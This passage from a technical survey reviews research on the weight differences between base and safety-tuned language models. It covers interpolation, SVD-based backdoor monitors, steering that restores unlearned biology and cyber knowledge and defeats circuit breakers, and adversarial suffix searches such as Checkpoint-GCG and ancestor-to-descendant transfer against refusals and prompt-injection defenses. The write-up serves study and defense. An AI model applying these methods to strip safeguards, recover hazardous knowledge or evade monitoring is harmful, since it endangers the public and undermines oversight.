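Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ gives the tuned model. Values in between blend the two, so a weight of 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the tuned model becomes 0.515 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Values above 1 exaggerate the changes from post-training, so the same weight becomes 0.56 at $\lambda = 2$. Negative values move the weights past the base model, away from the tuned one, much as emulated disalignment does with output probabilities.

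Blending the weights of a base model and its tuned version usually produces a working model because the two are so close, whereas blending working networks that are further apart can easily produce one that doesn't work. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found no sharp rise in error anywhere on the path between the base and tuned weights. Since the in-between models are usable language models, they could also serve as intermediate steps in a search for adversarial prompts.

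Because $\Delta$ contains everything that post-training changed, lowering $\lambda$ weakens skills along with safety, though not necessarily at the same rate. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured both while changing $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1. They mostly blended the weights along an arc, but blending along a straight line gave similar results. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-3-12B. ToxiGen tests how a model handles hate speech, and a higher score is safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and a higher score means more of that knowledge.

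| $\lambda$ | Following instructions | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (tuned) | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Moving a tenth of the way back toward the base model removed about two thirds of the ToxiGen improvement but almost no skill. If refusals of harmful requests disappeared as quickly, an attacker could remove them with very little loss of skill. But ToxiGen doesn't measure those refusals, and its score stays at 43 from the base model to the midpoint, which looks like the floor of the test.

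An older experiment that did count refusals found them more robust. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) interpolated between the weights of Llama-2-7B and its chat version and measured attack success on 80 AdvBench requests. With the chat model's own prompt format, attack success stayed equally low for some distance around the chat model. The results near the base model are unreliable because the keyword judge counted the base model's repetitions of the system prompt as refusals. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither shows how refusals and skills decline together on a recent model.

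Hu and colleagues argue that blending creates no new risk because the base model is already public and any blend is at least as safe. Their results don't quite support the second claim, since some Qwen2.5-7B blends scored up to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. More importantly, they ignore capability. A blend that was as permissive as the base model and nearly as capable as the tuned one would be more useful to an attacker than either model.

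Extrapolating past the tuned model didn't strengthen it. In the same study, the instruction-following score fell from 75.4% at $\lambda = 1.1$ to 10.3% at $\lambda = 2$, and the hard mathematics score fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) reported that extrapolation could improve aligned models without further training. But that method usually starts from a checkpoint that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the weight difference it extrapolates is smaller and contains less unrelated change than the difference from a raw base model.

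Reversing $\Delta$ may also be an inefficient way to remove safety. Peng and colleagues changed the weights of four chat models in random directions and found that refusals held up within a region they call a safety basin. Beyond it, refusals collapsed almost all at once, while capability declined gradually. *AsFT* (2025) found that the basin is wide along the line between an unaligned and an aligned model but narrow in a harmful direction perpendicular to that line. A short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can therefore remove refusals without moving the model back toward its base.

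### Breaking Δ into directions

Moving along the line treats $\Delta$ as a single object. To find out what it contains, researchers usually apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to one weight matrix at a time. A weight matrix turns an input vector $a$ into an output $Wa$, so training changes the output by $\Delta a$. SVD writes the change as a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

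where each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$, pushes the output in one direction $u_i$, and has a strength $\sigma_i$, called its singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For example,

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ -0.4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

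The difference in weights changes the output by (5, 0) for an input of (0.6, 0.8), but by only (0, 0.5) for an input of (−0.8, 0.6). The first piece accounts for 99% of the sum of squared singular values, so dropping the second would leave a good approximation. Audits of real models remove small changes in the same way.

The largest pieces may reveal what a model learned because of how training works. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, consider a matrix that trains repeatedly on a single input $v$. Each step adds a multiple of $g_t v^{\top}$, where $g_t$ describes how the output should change, so after $T$ steps the total is

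$$\Delta = -\eta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\right)v^{\top},$$

with $\eta$ the step size. However long the training lasts, this is a single piece of the kind that SVD finds. Real training uses many inputs, and the input to a given layer also shifts as earlier layers change. But if thousands of examples share a feature, such as a trigger phrase or a type of request, their contributions should pile up in similar directions, while unrelated ones spread out. This is a reason to look at the largest directions first, but it doesn't guarantee that each one corresponds to a recognizable behavior.

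### Monitoring a model with its weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor on this idea. In each layer, they decompose the change in two matrices that write to the model's activations, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part, and keep the strongest output directions, 40 per layer in total. They then run ordinary conversations through the tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. The monitor flags a later input if any of its similarities falls outside the recorded range. It needs no examples of the behavior it is meant to catch.

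If $n-1$ ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary conversation has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new low and the same chance of setting a new high. Either would be a false alarm, so with $t$ directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan first tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase is present. On average, it caught at least 93% of triggered conversations for eight of the nine combinations of training method and trigger type, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. It caught 67% for the ninth, although the paper's text gives 93% as the minimum for all nine. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The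 words seem to be only part of the reason, because retraining the model with rarer ones raised the rate for complete conversations only to 70%, though the monitor caught more triggers before the model had answered (53% instead of 27%).

Most of these tests were easier than comparing a commercial chat model with its base, because the reference checkpoint was usually a chat model and $\Delta$ therefore contained little besides the backdoor. For five models from a public competition, which had acquired their backdoors during reinforcement learning, the researchers used the Llama-2-7B base model as the reference instead. The monitor still caught 99.8% of triggered conversations. A monitor that measured only the distance between the two models' activations caught between 12% and 97%, depending on the model, at a false alarm rate of 2%. The directions in $\Delta$ therefore provided information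 beyond the size of the activation difference.

Results on unlearned models were more mixed. The monitor flagged 91% of Harry Potter questions to a model that had supposedly forgotten the books. It also flagged 95% of harmful requests to a "circuit breaker" model, which is trained to scramble its activations when it starts to produce harmful content. But it flagged only 36% of the relevant questions to Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to disrupt its activations on hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

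### Recovering what training suppressed

The same directions can also be used to undo a change. When an activation triggers the alarm for a direction, one can subtract its component along that direction, as Arditi and colleagues did to remove refusal. They found their direction by comparing prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan get theirs from the weights. The correction is made while the tuned model runs and leaves the weights of both the base and tuned models unchanged.

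On Zephyr-RMU, this brought back a good deal of the suppressed knowledge with little effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Zephyr model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Steered, 0.94% false alarms | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| Steered, 8.54% false alarms | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

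The paper describes the last row as recovering 76.92% of the original biology performance and 38.61% of the original cybersecurity performance. These percentages are actually shares of the points that unlearning had removed (25.0 of 32.5 for biology and 6.1 of 15.8 for cybersecurity). The larger recovery required a more sensitive alarm, which also interfered with ordinary conversations about nine times as often.

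For the circuit-breaker model, the researchers combined steering with a compliant opening for the model's answer. This attack succeeded 82.08% of the time on HarmBench, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0% for the opening without steering. The paper reports an increase from 9.6%, but that figure comes from a different attack, on the input embeddings. The paper gives no success rate for steering alone, so it is unclear how much the opening contributes.

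The Harry Potter model resisted steering, even though the monitor had reliably recognized its topic. Its makers had fine-tuned it on text with altered facts, so it had learned wrong answers in place of the right ones. In the example that Zhong and Raghunathan print, steering made the model mention Harry Potter again, but it attributed the books to R. L. Stine and invented a planet for one of the creatures. The training of Zephyr-RMU and the circuit-breaker model disrupts the activations on certain inputs but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so the later layers can use that knowledge once the disruption is removed. Sharma and Trivedi recovered some of RMU's knowledge by removing a single direction, which fits this explanation. The explanation is still a plausible guess, because it rests on only one model of the resistant kind and one printed example.

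These recoveries matter more to an auditor than to an attacker. Computing $\Delta$ requires the earlier checkpoint, and anyone who has that can use that model directly. The original Zephyr model scores 63.7 on the biology test, better than any steered version. But steering does show that the unlearned model still contains much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Steering would help an attacker more if it worked without the earlier checkpoint. Zhong and Raghunathan tried detecting backdoors by decomposing the tuned weights alone, and the results ranged from perfect detection to almost none, depending on the model.

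### What the directions show in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the released chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models. They ran a million conversations through each chat model, collected the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what each group had in common. Refusals appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama, 5.4% for Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. Many other descriptions were about translation, mathematics or where a sentence broke off, as expected if safety is a small part of post-training.

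Some descriptions led to findings that the researchers could check. Emoji appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen and in one or two each for OLMo and Llama. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and such prompts made up about 0.1% of the OLMo training examples the researchers sampled.

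The absence of a direction is much weaker evidence. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's sampled training data, but no description mentioned it. The researchers suggest that data can be present in training without changing the model's behavior much. The labels may also have missed it, because GPT-5.1 had to summarize ten conversations in ten words. A longer description of one Llama direction mentioned Chinese political texts, but the ten-word version left them out. This kind of audit also can't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear in the conversations.

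A developer who wanted to hide something could defeat the comparison by reordering the model's hidden dimensions. The model would behave exactly as before, but subtracting the base weights would produce a meaningless difference. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an auditor would notice, because $\Delta$ would be far too large.

### Is there a separate safety component?

If some part of $\Delta$ affected only safety, a developer could protect it during later fine-tuning or add it back afterward. An attacker could subtract it and keep everything else the model learned in post-training. Researchers disagree about whether such a part exists.

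The case for it comes mostly from repairing models that have lost their refusals. A safety vector is the weights of a safe model minus those of an unsafe relative, and adding it to such a model can restore the refusals. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), which adjusts both weights and activations, lowered attack success on AdvBench from 57–92% to 16–52% across three fine-tuned models. Adding a plain safety vector also tends to damage other skills, and Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, tried to filter out the part that causes this.

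They fine-tuned a copy of a chat model on 500 harmful examples and subtracted the copy's weights from the original's to get a safety vector $\delta$. Neither model is a base model, so $\delta$ is much narrower than the $\Delta$ of a base and tuned pair. They then ran the original model on 128 harmful requests with its own refusals, and used SVD to find the main directions of the activations in each layer. If the columns of $U$ are the strongest of these directions, the repaired model is

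$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{damaged}} + \alpha\, U U^{\top}\delta,$$

where multiplying by $UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions. (The full method also gives the stronger directions more weight.)

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 4% of AdvBench requests after fine-tuning on news classification data with some harmful examples mixed in. An earlier repair method, which adds an unfiltered safety vector, raised the refusal rate to 51% but lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 69%. The filtered vector raised the refusal rate to 100%, with an accuracy of 85%.

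Another test is better evidence for a separate component. The researchers gave the same Llama model extra safety training, which raised its refusals on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the filtered part of that change in weights to the original model also gave 98% refusals, with an instruction-following score of 81.9. Filtering therefore separated the added safety from the damage to other skills, at least in this case. These comparisons don't count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could miss some overcaution.

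Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea more directly on five Llama and Qwen models. They took $\Delta$ from each base and chat pair and asked whether its strongest directions were specific to safety. They fine-tuned the chat model separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, keeping only that part should have preserved the harmful update's effect much better than the mathematical one's. The table shows the results with half of the directions, alongside those for directions from a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

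| Model | Math accuracy, chat model to full update | Top half | Random half | Harmfulness, chat model to full update | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.80 to 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 to 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 to 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.30 to 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
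| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 to 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The top directions did better than random ones for both updates, and Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they are simply directions in which any change has a large effect. But in Llama 2 their advantage was larger for harmfulness. The top half preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 25% for the random half, while the figures for mathematics were 60% and 50%. The advantage also tends to be larger for harmfulness in the three Qwen models, but in Llama 3.2 1B it is about the same for both updates. So the top directions aren't specific to safety, but they may be somewhat more relevant to it than random ones.

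In their next experiment, which resembles an actual defense, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the top directions. They hoped to remove the harmful behavior and keep the mathematical ability, but both declined. Removing the top directions hurt mathematical ability more than removing random ones did.

The researchers also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (identical). Safety training and harmful fine-tuning push refusals in opposite directions, so if safety had its own region of weight space, these two updates should overlap most. In the chat models, the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. That could be partly because the researchers produced both with short fine-tuning runs from the same chat model, whereas the developer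 produced $\Delta$ in a much longer process. But when the researchers did the safety training themselves, its update overlapped most with the mathematical one, which is harder to explain this way.

In the final test, activations on two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on mathematics problems. This result is compatible with a refusal direction. If activations on harmful and harmless prompts each had 100 main directions and shared 99 of them, the overlap would be 0.99, but the remaining direction could still separate them perfectly.

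Both papers could be right, since they started from different weight differences and filtered them differently. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues used two models that differed by a short harmful fine-tuning run, or by extra safety training, and chose their directions from activations on harmful requests. Their results justify using a vector filtered this way for repair, but they don't establish that it contains all of a model's safety, or that subtracting it from a chat model would remove only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues' results mean that neither attackers nor defenders should expect to find safety by taking the largest directions of $\Delta$, but they don't rule out some other direction that a different method could find.

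*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) suggests why safety can look simple in activations and complicated in weights. It trained models for several subject areas, each with and without safety data, and compared the weight changes that restored safety. Changes from different areas had an average cosine similarity of just 0.028, although their effects on activations were similar. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose requests in one area produce the activation (1, 0) and requests in another produce (0, 1). The matrices

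$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

then add the same vector, (1, 0), to the output in their own areas, but they have no nonzero entry in common and a cosine similarity of zero. A single refusal direction in activation space can therefore depend on many unrelated weight changes.

Searching for individual safety weights instead of directions has a similar problem. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that changing a real safety region should affect safety but not other abilities, and that searches using different harmful examples should find the same region. They tested the last requirement by running each of several published search methods on ten datasets. They divided the number of weights or neurons found by all ten searches by the number found by at least one,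 and the result was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. After they removed weights or neurons that also mattered for ordinary tasks, it was always below 0.4 and sometimes close to zero.

Requiring ten searches to agree is strict. If each search found a random 90% of one true region and nothing else, only about 35% of that region ($0.9^{10}$) would appear in all ten. So the first set of figures could come from a fairly stable region found by imperfect methods. The drop after removing the shared parts is harder to explain this way, and it is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that much of what safety depends on also serves other purposes.

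Some researchers think the safety component exists but is hard to see in a model's ordinary coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and builds a small safety subspace from the features that distinguish safe behavior from unsafe. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and skills as entangled and re-expresses the weights so that later fine-tuning can keep them separate.

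The answer may also depend on how the developer trained the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of safety updates with those of the original weights. The similarity was generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning but typically below 0.1 with LoRA, so the LoRA update was nearly separate from what the model already did. A separate update does less damage to the model's other skills, but it may also be easier to remove. Sharma and Trivedi's stitching experiments suggest it is, since refusals that Llama models had learned through LoRA failed much earlier than those learned through full fine-tuning.

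## Using earlier checkpoints to search for adversarial prompts

Someone who can only send text to a model, and so can't swap its activations or edit its weights, can still search for prompts that get past its safety training. A checkpoint from before or partway through that training can make the search much easier. The search produces ordinary text, so the prompts it finds may also work on a related model that runs on a company's servers.

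### How suffix search works

The standard method for finding an adversarial suffix, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. The attacker picks a target text $y^*$, usually the opening of a compliant answer, and looks for the suffix $s$ that maximizes

$$f(s;\theta) = \log P_\theta(y^* \mid p \,\|\, s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $p$ is the prompt and $\|$ joins the two strings. Trying every suffix is impossible, since even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow $10^{50}$ combinations. GCG instead starts from an arbitrary suffix and computes the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input tokens, which gives a rough estimate of which single-token swaps would help most. It tries some of those swaps on the model, keeps the best one and repeats, until the model writes the target or the budget runs out.

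A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck. Suppose that a suffix has two tokens, each either A or B, and that the target has these log probabilities:

| Suffix | Early checkpoint | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| AA | −4 | −10 |
| AB | −3 | −11 |
| BA | −3.5 | −11 |
| BB | −1 | −2 |

On the defended model, a search that starts at AA and accepts only improvements stops immediately because both possible swaps make the suffix worse. On the early checkpoint, the same search moves from AA to AB and then to BB. BB is also the best suffix for the defended model, so an attacker can use it there without searching further.

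### Checkpoints as stepping stones

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues at Imperial College London turned this idea into a method called Checkpoint-GCG in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025). The method first finds a suffix that works on the undefended model, then uses it to start a search on a checkpoint from slightly later in the defensive training. It continues this way up to the finished model.

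The researchers tested defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page the model is processing. StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt marked as data, and SecAlign uses DPO for the same purpose. The researchers applied each defense to three models from 2023 and 2024, and picked about 100 checkpoints per run from the points where training was changing the model most. The injected instruction was to print one harmless word, and an attack succeeded if the answer began with that word, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of what is harmful. Each figure in the table covers 50 prompts.

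| Defense and model | Ordinary GCG, usual budget | Ordinary GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The abstract describes this as an increase from near zero to as high as 96%. Only Llama with SecAlign comes close to this, and ordinary GCG had already broken StruQ on Mistral. The defenses' developers had reported most of the near-zero rates, such as 0% and 1% for SecAlign on Llama and Mistral. Yang and colleagues got higher rates from the same attack, and suspect that the original code optimized suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with another. Their paper is also inconsistent about ordinary GCG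 against StruQ on Llama, giving 26% in one table and 42% in another.

The gain over ordinary GCG is still large, and extra computation doesn't explain it, because giving ordinary GCG the same number of steps barely helped in most cases. Other starting points worked much less well. Against SecAlign on Llama, starting from random strings left the success rate at 6%, and starting from a suffix that had already worked on a different prompt raised it to 16%. Three published improvements to the search algorithm reached between 2% and 16%. Using earlier checkpoints also helped BEAST, a different algorithm that uses no gradients, raising its success rate against the same model from 0% to 80% on 20 prompts.

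Why does a suffix survive from one checkpoint to the next? A single training step of size $\eta$ on a loss $\ell$ changes the suffix's score by a small amount:

$$f(s;\theta_{i+1}) \approx f(s;\theta_i) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta f(s;\theta_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i).$$

Each step of defensive training tends to lower the score only slightly, and swapping a few tokens can recover the loss. The argument also assumes that the best suffix changes smoothly as the weights change. That can't be literally true, because a suffix is made of discrete tokens, and the paper offers the argument only as intuition.

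Measurements of attention fit this account. Suffixes from later checkpoints shifted more of the finished model's attention from the user's instruction toward the injected one, even though the search had not yet used the finished model. Most of the shift came from checkpoints between the 10th and 50th training steps, which also took up most of the search.

The steps between checkpoints have to be small. On 20 prompts against SecAlign on Llama, the attack succeeded every time with 64 well-chosen checkpoints, 90% of the time with 29, 50% with 19 and 20% with five. Those five included the undefended and finished models, so someone with only these two would probably gain little from the method without some way to fill the gap between them.

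### Filling the gap by interpolation

An attacker who lacks the intermediate checkpoints can approximate them by blending the weights of the two models. Yang and colleagues made 51 interpolated states between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its SecAlign version and ran the search through them. It succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.9% to 97.2%). The average attack took 1,205 steps, or about an hour on one A100 GPU at the paper's rate of three seconds a step. The 29 real checkpoints gave the same success rate on this small sample, but took 1,475 steps. Anyone who can download both models can therefore mount the attack, even if the developer never releases the checkpoints in between.

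However, the "base" model in this test is an instruct model. The researchers started from instruct models because earlier work had found them more robust than true base models. SecAlign is also a LoRA fine-tune aimed at one behavior, whereas training a raw base model into a finished chat model is a much longer process that changes nearly everything. If refusal appears abruptly during that training, a suffix could stop working, and the search might not recover it unless the attacker used very closely spaced checkpoints. No published work seems to have tested this.

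A small experiment on refusals gave a weaker result. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct further safety training and searched through 89 of its checkpoints for suffixes that would make it answer harmful requests. Judged by refusal keywords, the attack succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary GCG. A stricter grader gave it an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.34. Ordinary GCG had only its usual budget this time, so some of the gain may come from the checkpoint search's extra steps. The starting model also already refused harmful requests, which made the early checkpoints less useful.

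An attacker may not need an earlier checkpoint. Yang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zi Wang and others, who weakened safety-tuned chat models and used the weakened versions to find suffixes that worked on the originals. They also note that newer attacks have since broken both StruQ and SecAlign without access to checkpoints. This makes Checkpoint-GCG useful to developers as an early warning, since they already have the checkpoints and can add the suffixes it finds to training. When the researchers fine-tuned the defended Llama model on suffixes from Checkpoint-GCG, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from ordinary GCG lowered it to 85%. The training and the test used the same injected instruction, so the protection may not extend to others.

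### From a public ancestor to its descendants

Interpolation requires the finished model's weights, which a company may keep private. Without them, an attacker can only search on a related public model and hope that the suffix transfers. In one test, Yang and colleagues optimized a single suffix on ten prompts against Llama 3 with SecAlign, then tried it on a separately released model that combines Llama 3.1 with a newer version of the defense. The suffix worked 63.9% of the time. Suffixes from the defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on that model.

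Tan and colleagues studied this kind of transfer systematically. They took eight public models and fine-tuned each on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. They then searched for suffixes on the public ancestor and tried them on its descendants. Their transfer success rate counts a request only if the suffix works on both models:

$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(\text{ancestor's answer}_i\big)\, J\big(\text{descendant's answer}_i\big),$$

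where the judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful answer. The table shows averages over the five descendants on 100 AdvBench requests. The suffixes in the third column come from a joint search on Llama-2-7B's chat model and Vicuna, which are unrelated to most of the targets.

| Ancestor | GCG on the ancestor | GCG on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna | GCG on the descendant itself | Probe-guided search on the ancestor |
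|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 1.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 9.0% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 2.8% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 21.8% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

The joint search includes Llama-2-7B itself, so its high success rate on that model's descendants is expected. For six of the other seven ancestors, suffixes found on the ancestor worked better than those from the joint search, often by a wide margin. The exception was DeepSeek. The comparison is imperfect because a joint search differs from a search on one model, but the researchers also ran ordinary GCG separately on each of seven ancestors and found the same pattern. Suffixes from the joint search almost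 never worked on Llama-2-13B's descendants, even though Llama-2-7B comes from the same developer and model family.

The last column comes from an attempt to predict transfer. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell from the ancestor's activations whether a suffix would also work on a descendant. They trained it with some descendants and tested it on another. For Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was about 75% or better from around the 15th layer onward. The researchers labeled a suffix non-transferable if it failed on the ancestor, and they don't mention removing such failures. The probe may therefore partly detect whether a suffix works at all, which is easier.

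The probe is useful for attacks either way. If $u_m$ is the direction that separates the two groups for descendant $m$, the attacker can favor suffixes that move the ancestor's activation $h$ along the average of these directions,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[h(x \,\|\, s) - h(x)\big]^{\top}u_m,$$

while also pushing toward success on the ancestor. The descendants used here are the attacker's own fine-tunes or public ones, and the target stays out of reach until the end. With one such stand-in the method reached 59% on a Llama-2-7B descendant, and with three it reached 67%. It even did better than running GCG directly on the target, which reflects a better search objective more than any advantage of working on the ancestor.

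This stronger method also depends less on ancestry. Suffixes from the matching ancestor usually transferred best, but many mismatched pairs still exceeded 60%, and suffixes from Qwen-7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen-7B's own. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a study of 20 open-weight models and 33 attacks, offers a reason. It found that transfer depends on how similarly two models represent harmless prompts and on how strongly the attack works on the source model. Close relatives represent these prompts similarly, but a strong enough attack can partly compensate when the models are less similar.

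A similar approach works on models that take images. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) optimizes an image on a public Qwen2-VL model while simulating the changes that fine-tuning might make to the part of the model that processes images. The attack's success rate on fine-tuned variants was above 86.5%, though only about half of the answers counted as toxic. When Tan and colleagues adapted the idea to text, the success rate was between 13% and 40%.

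Because the ancestors were already safety-tuned, these results show that weaknesses pass down a line of models, not what an attacker could learn from a raw base model. The descendants had been through only one pass over an ordinary dataset and kept nearly all of their ancestors' refusal, so they inherited both the safety training and its gaps. The results also leave open what exactly the descendants inherit, because two ancestors from different developers differ in their pretraining data, their safety training and the particular run that produced them. (A company can also disguise its inheritance by secretly rearranging the public weights before fine-tuning, which is the defense that the paper proposes.)

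### Does the weakness come from the pretraining run?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) separated these possibilities using 75 base models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of pretraining data. The three models differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 tuned models. They then sampled 20 answers from each tuned model to each of 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts and measured how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

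To compare two models, they correlated these rates across prompts and corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers. The correction divides the correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the models' reliabilities, meaning how well each model's results agree with a repeat of the same test. For example, a raw correlation of 0.930 between two models that each have a reliability of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

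| What two tuned models share, besides safety training | Correlation | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | The best attack template is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | Not given |

Two models from the same run broke on almost the same prompts. A new run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. This ranking held for all 25 data collections. This is good evidence that models inherit their weaknesses from a shared ancestor, which here is a true base model with no safety training. The data mattered more for how often a model broke overall, explaining about half of the variation between models.

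Even the same seed didn't reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, with identical initial weights and data order, but small differences in GPU arithmetic made the results diverge. Tuned models from these runs had an average correlation of 0.844 across runs, not much higher than the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. So an attacker who retrains a model from its published data and code will get a poor substitute for a withheld base checkpoint, at least at this size.

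A published base model can also be a poor substitute. While checking their training procedure, the researchers found that the Allen Institute had fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B from weights in a different branch of the repository than the ones named on its model card. A model they tuned from the named weights had a correlation of only 0.811 with the institute's version, compared with 0.949 for one tuned from the correct branch. An attacker or auditor who relies on the model card could unknowingly lose most of the benefit of having the base model.

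Someone who doesn't know a tuned model's ancestor can often identify it. Using the prompts that broke one tuned model, the researchers picked out the other model from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates every time. With 50 random prompts, they did so 98% of the time. They showed this only for models with the same safety training, not for models a company had fine-tuned in its own way. Tan and colleagues cite other methods that identify a fine-tuned model's source with over 90% accuracy from its answers alone.

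For an attacker with a strong jailbreak, though, lineage matters less than the correlations suggest. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model broke another model from the same run 99.4% as often, a model from a different run on the same data 93.1% as often, and a model trained on different data 91.9% as often. Some prompts work on nearly every model. The prompts in this study came from public collections, whereas suffixes optimized on a single model seem to depend much more on lineage, as in Tan and colleagues' tests with ordinary GCG.

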